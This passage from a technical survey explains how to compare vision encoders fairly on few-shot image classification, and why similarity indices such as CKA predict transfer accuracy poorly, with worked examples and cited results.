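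Easy datasets make differences between encoders look small. On flowers, DINOv2-small scores 99.6% and DINOv2-base 99.9%, a gap of 0.3 points, but the small model makes four times as many errors. Confidence intervals also become misleading when accuracy is near 100%. Lafargue and colleagues compared fine-tuning with logistic regression on one-shot bird tasks using DINOv2 and found a difference of 0.000 ± 0.000, because the methods tied on every task.

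Luo and colleagues left pets, food and Caltech101 out of FEWTRANS because modern encoders nearly reach the maximum accuracy on them, though they kept flowers, on which three of the ten encoders they tested score at least 99.6%. They also left out Stanford Cars because many of its images are mislabelled. A correct prediction counts as an error when the test label is wrong, and one mislabelled image in a small support set can distort a class mean. The standard benchmark of 11 datasets for adapting CLIP includes all four of the excluded datasets. Bensaid and colleagues now average 91.4% on this benchmark at sixteen shots with PE-Core, and adding DINOv3's features raises that by only 0.2 points.

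The choice of datasets can also decide which encoder has the better average. In the comparison of ten encoders, DINOv2-base has a better average than CLIP, although CLIP beats it on six of the ten datasets. Without the fungi and plant disease datasets, CLIP would have the better average, 86.9% to 85.9%.

### How the experimenter adapts the encoder

A linear probe and fine-tuning can rank encoders differently, as MAE's results showed. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that MAE's developers argued the two measures are uncorrelated. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, found that the two rose together almost linearly, but it compared the same network after different lengths of training. Both can be right, because a probe may rank versions of one encoder well but fail to rank encoders pretrained in different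 ways.

Comparing one encoder's linear-probe accuracy with other encoders' fine-tuned accuracy can reverse their ranking. When all are fine-tuned, CLIP's image encoder beats all five modern ImageNet-1K encoders on average, which score 77.4% to 78.0%. Its linear-probe score of 77.2% would place it below all five.

Researchers also disagree about whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. Lafargue and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO on nine datasets and found fine-tuning significantly better than simpler classifiers in four of 36 comparisons and significantly worse in 14. They acknowledge that this result depends on their particular settings. Luo and colleagues averaged over many settings, and this difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

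The choice of test images can also change whether fine-tuning or a linear probe scores higher. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that fine-tuning was more accurate than a linear probe on five of six datasets when the test images resembled the training images, with average accuracies of 85.1% and 82.9%. The probe usually did better when the test images came from a different source. The training sets had at least 20,000 images, so the size of the effect may differ in few-shot tasks.

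The meaning of "few-shot" varies. In work on self-supervised encoders, it typically means fine-tuning on 1% or 10% of the training labels, according to *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024). For ImageNet, that is about 13 or 128 images per class.

Giving only one of two encoders the class names can also reverse their ranking. The table shows the average accuracies, in per cent, that Bensaid and colleagues report over 11 datasets.

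| Labelled images per class | CLIP, no names | DINOv3, no names | CLIP with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 62.0 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 74.5 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| 16 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 81.4 |

At one shot, CLIP leads DINOv3 by 9 points with class names but trails by 16 without them. From four shots on, DINOv3 leads either way. Bensaid and colleagues took the first column from earlier work that used a different probe, so not all of the gain is due to names. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, changing only the probe's starting weights from random numbers to the vectors of the class names. This raised one-shot accuracy from 30.4% to 61.3%.

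Smaller implementation details also affect accuracy. In the same experiments, one-shot accuracy fell from 61.3% to 48.7% when the probe's weight vectors were allowed to vary in length. Bensaid and colleagues found that a popular software library can, without warning, load CLIP's weights into a network with a slightly different activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input. This mismatch lowered zero-shot accuracy by up to 16 points.

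### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. **Check the encoders.** Reproduce a published accuracy for each one before comparing them, which catches loading mistakes. State what is known about overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes.
2. **Draw the tasks once.** Save the classes, support images and query images, and run every encoder on all of them. This prevents a lucky draw from favouring one encoder and allows a paired comparison.
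3. **Use enough tasks.** If the differences between two encoders have a standard deviation of $s$ points, a 95% interval of ±$h$ points takes about $(1.96\,s/h)^2$ tasks. In the comparison of fine-tuning and LoRA, $s$ was typically about 4, so ±0.5 points would take about 250 tasks. Different encoders will usually need more.
4. **Include the uncertainty from the images.** Resample the dataset's images many times and repeat the paired comparison on each sample, without letting copies of an image enter both the support and query sets. Report how many distinct classes the tasks use, since no resampling of images can show what would happen with others.
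5. **Choose settings without the target's labels.** Tune on a separate dataset or average over a grid, with the same number of settings for every encoder. If a method needs validation images, count them as shots and let its competitors train on the same number.
6. **Keep the number of classes and shots the same when comparing datasets.** Report the accuracy of guessing next to each result.
7. **Give every class equal weight** when some have more test images than others, and include tasks with unequal shots if the intended use will have them.
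8. **Report every dataset separately.** Mark those with many wrong labels or accuracies near 100%, and check whether leaving out one or two datasets changes the order of the averages.
9. **Report both a linear probe and fine-tuning.** Test image-text encoders with and without class names, and compare only the results without names when the question is about image features.

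## Whether similar representations transfer alike

A fair comparison of two encoders' accuracies takes labelled images and hundreds of tasks. Some researchers instead compare the encoders' features directly, which needs no labels. They run both encoders on the same images and calculate a similarity index, which is high when the two sets of features are arranged in much the same way. But when one encoder works well on a dataset, a second with similar features on that dataset often does not, because the features that dominate the index may not be the ones a classifier needs.

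### What linear CKA compares

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed what became the most popular index, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of $X$ be one encoder's feature vectors for $n$ images and the rows of $Y$ the other's for the same images, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

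where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Another way to get the same number is to make a table for each encoder of the inner products between every pair of images. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

CKA can compare encoders with different numbers of features. Rotating all the feature vectors, reordering the features or multiplying them all by the same number does not change it, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they proved that an index that is unchanged by every invertible linear map gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent features as images.

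CKA became common largely because of one test. The test used ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. A similarity index should match each layer of one network to the layer in the same position in another. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% to 15.1% for five indices based on canonical correlation. CKA also agreed with linear probes on a network eight times as deep. More than half of its layers had high CKA similarity to the last layer, and probe accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through.

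The layer test shows that CKA can identify corresponding layers in two networks. It does not test whether encoders with similar features classify new classes equally well.

### Losing the class while CKA stays near 1

Suppose an encoder's features have two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1. The first reflects the background of the photograph. The second is +1 for every heron and −1 for every crane. If we delete the second direction, CKA between the old and new features is

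$$\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100}\approx 0.99995,$$

but nothing is left to tell a heron from a crane. The table also shows what happens if we delete the background instead. The errors are for the nearest-class-mean rule, with a normally distributed background.

| Features | CKA with the original | Error, class means known | Error, one labelled image per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0% | 48% |
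| Class direction deleted | 0.99995 | 50% | 50% |
| Background deleted | 0.01 | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the background makes one-shot classification perfect but lowers CKA with the original representation almost to zero. In general, deleting a principal direction with variance $\lambda$ leaves a CKA of $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2/\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$, where the sum is over all the original principal directions. The drop in CKA therefore depends on the direction's squared variance, whether or not the direction separates any classes. The direction that separates two classes may hold only a tiny part of the total variance, so deleting it can leave CKA almost unchanged.

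Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in real features. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components (the main directions of variation), starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random weights. The change was not detectable with CKA until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentence sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

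Orthogonal Procrustes distance did better. It rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. It detected the change after about 85% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. It is not a complete remedy, because deleting the class direction in the heron example produces a squared Procrustes distance of only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2.

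### Large falls in CKA that leave accuracy intact

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that when some of the images move together in feature space, CKA between the old and new features approaches a limit, usually a low one, as the distance moved grows. If only one typical image moves, the limit is about $\sqrt{D}/n$, where $D$ is the effective dimension of the features and $n$ is the number of images. With 10,000 images and an effective dimension of 100, moving one image far enough can lower CKA to about 0.001.

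One test used the features of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Moving a whole class away from the others, in a direction that did not cross a linear classifier's boundaries, quickly brought the CKA between the original and altered features close to 0. The classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving a single image had a similar effect on CKA, but only at much larger distances. Moving a class further from its neighbours helps few-shot learning, so CKA can be low even when the representation has improved.

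Davari and colleagues also trained a network so that the CKA values between its layers formed whatever pattern they chose, while its outputs stayed nearly the same. When the pattern was a Christmas tree, accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. Nobody would train an encoder this way by accident, and the researchers say some of their transformations may not occur in many applications. But people who download an encoder often do not know why its features are arranged as they are.

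Copying features can have the same effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero between networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose two encoders both record wing shape and colour, as independent features with equal variance. If one has 100 copies of wing shape and one of colour, and the other has one of wing shape and 100 of colour, the CKA between them is 0.02. A linear probe with plenty of labelled images could do equally well on either encoder, but the nearest-class-mean rule might not, because the copied feature counts 100 times in every distance.

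Irrelevant noise also lowers CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong noise in many new dimensions reduces CKA to at most around $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the original features and $n$ is the number of data points. For $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is about 0.1, even though the original features are still there. Here a low CKA does suggest that few-shot learning may suffer, because noise in many directions makes class means harder to estimate.

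### When the inputs are alike, or few

Two photographs with nearly identical pixels usually get similar features from any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues found in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) that this can make unrelated networks look alike. They compared first-layer features on 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two ResNets with large random changes to every weight had a CKA similarity of 0.99, while an ImageNet ResNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had only 0.95.

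Their correction subtracts the part of each encoder's similarity table that similarity between the raw images explains. They replace the encoder's table $K$ with $K-\hat\alpha K_0$, where $K_0$ contains the inner products between raw images and $\hat\alpha$ is chosen by least squares. They then remove any negative eigenvalues and calculate CKA. After the correction, CKA was 0.43 for the random pair and higher, at 0.72, for the related pair, as one would expect.

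The problem is worse across domains, because the images in one domain may resemble each other more than those in another. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network separately on photographs, clip art, sketches and doodles, expecting it to change more for domains further from ImageNet. The rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the domains was 0.80, and the correction raised it to 0.90. With a language model and texts in four languages, the correlation was −0.36 for ordinary CKA, which is the wrong sign, and 0.92 for the corrected version. Each test covered only four domains, but the change of sign still suggests that the correction matters.

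The correction helps least in the last layers, whose features few-shot classifiers normally use. It worked well in the early blocks of a network, but from the fifth of eight blocks onwards, neither the corrected nor the uncorrected measure reliably distinguished pairs of trained networks from random ones. The correction also barely raised the measure's average rank correlation with accuracy on corrupted images, from 0.139 to 0.145.

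Part of the 0.99 may have come from using only 20 images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that ordinary CKA tends towards 1, even for random, unrelated features, as the number of features grows relative to the number of images. If both encoders have $p$ independent, normally distributed features, CKA on $n$ images is roughly $p/(p+n)$. With 768 features, that is 0.97 for the 25 labelled images of a 5-way 5-shot task and 0.07 for 10,000 images.

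The bias arises mainly because each image's inner product with itself is large in both tables. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a corrected estimator that sets those entries to zero. Corrected CKA can range from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated features. It is the better choice for comparing encoders on a small support set, though an estimate from 25 images will still be noisy.

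### Geometric stability

All these indices compare two encoders. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, first posted in January 2026, proposes a measure for a single one. It asks whether half of an encoder's features would arrange the images in the same way as the other half:

1. Split the features at random into two halves.
2. In each half, calculate the cosine distance between every pair of images.
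3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.
4. Repeat for 30 random splits and take the average.

Stability is near 1 if the same information is spread over many features, and near 0 if the two halves arrange the images differently. CKA cannot detect whether information is spread this way. When Raju rotated a set of features so that each one lined up with a principal component, stability fell from 0.903 to almost zero, but CKA between the original and rotated features was exactly 1.

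Raju measured stability in 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families, on six datasets, and used LogME to estimate how well each would transfer. Without DINOv2, the rank correlation between stability and LogME across families was 0.21 and not statistically significant. DINOv2 was the clearest case of high LogME with low stability. It had the highest LogME of all families on flowers and the second highest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but was last or next to last for stability on all three datasets. On satellite images, it was among the most stable.

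The large DINOv3 and DINOv2 models both had a LogME of about 1.1, but stability on CIFAR-10 was 0.73 for DINOv3 and 0.34 for DINOv2. The two generations differ in many parts of their training, so the comparison does not show which change raised stability.

LogME often ranks encoders poorly, so the study is weak evidence about the accuracy these models would reach. Rotating a representation can lower its stability from 0.9 to zero, but it preserves every distance between images, so it cannot change any nearest-class-mean prediction. This is a better reason to doubt that stability matters for ordinary few-shot classification.

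Stability should matter more to someone who plans to discard some of the features. To test this, Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of each model's features and measured how much accuracy varied. Among models with similar LogME, accuracy varied less for the more stable ones on five of the six datasets, with partial correlations from −0.32 to −0.51. On most datasets, LogME predicted this variation better than stability did. On flowers, DINOv2 had the lowest stability of any family, yet its accuracy varied the least, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, presumably because a random half of its features was enough to recognise the flowers.

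### When a similarity index is informative

If CKA is exactly 1, the two sets of features differ only by a rotation, a change of scale and a shift of the whole set. The nearest-class-mean rule then makes the same predictions with both encoders on those images. The heron example shows that the predictions can differ even when CKA is 0.99995.

Two encoders can agree less closely and still make identical predictions on one-shot tasks. The nearest-class-mean rule then picks the closest labelled image, so it is enough for the encoders to put all distances in the same order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that such encoders can still have a low CKA, because CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes two newer indices that compare only the order, the Triplet and Quadruplet Similarity Indices. These are closer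 to what a one-shot classifier uses, but they average over all images, so they can be high even when the encoders disagree about the few classes in a task.

Unless two representations match perfectly, how well a similarity index predicts differences in transfer depends on how different the encoders are. Ding and colleagues compared 70 sets of features from different layers of five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The less similar a layer was to the best one, the larger the gap in probe accuracy tended to be. With CKA as the index, the rank correlation was 0.51 on CIFAR-100 and 0.37 on house numbers. These comparisons included early and late layers, which have large gaps in accuracy between them. Among 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes distance.

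Recent benchmarks have not shown any one similarity measure to be clearly best. *ReSi* (2024) tests, among other things, whether less similar networks differ more in accuracy. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used ReSi to compare new measures with 24 existing ones, and notes that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task. Each of these accuracy tests uses 45 pairs of networks that differ only in their random seed, so the results may not apply to a choice between models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

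In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) calculated the similarity (CKA) between every pair of 64 very different vision models on 23 datasets. Pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be so on another, with an average correlation of 0.76 between datasets. But similarities on aircraft and medical images correlated poorly with those on almost all other datasets, so CKA on ImageNet is a bad substitute for CKA on such images.

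Ciernik and colleagues then compared the CKA of each pair of models with the difference in their accuracy. On datasets of one kind of object, such as flowers, similar models had similar accuracies, and no two accurate models were dissimilar. The relationship was weak on ImageNet, where many accurate models had quite different features, and on specialised datasets such as medical images. They suggest that closely related classes can only be separated by a few specific features, which every good model must learn, while models can classify varied images accurately in several ways.

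Even where the relationship is strong, CKA only indicates the size of the gap in few-shot performance between two encoders. It can't identify the better one because its value is the same whichever encoder comes first. If one encoder is already known to do well on flowers, CKA on flower images could help decide which others to test first. For medical images, or for two encoders that already look very similar, testing the encoders on a few hundred few-shot tasks would be a much better guide.
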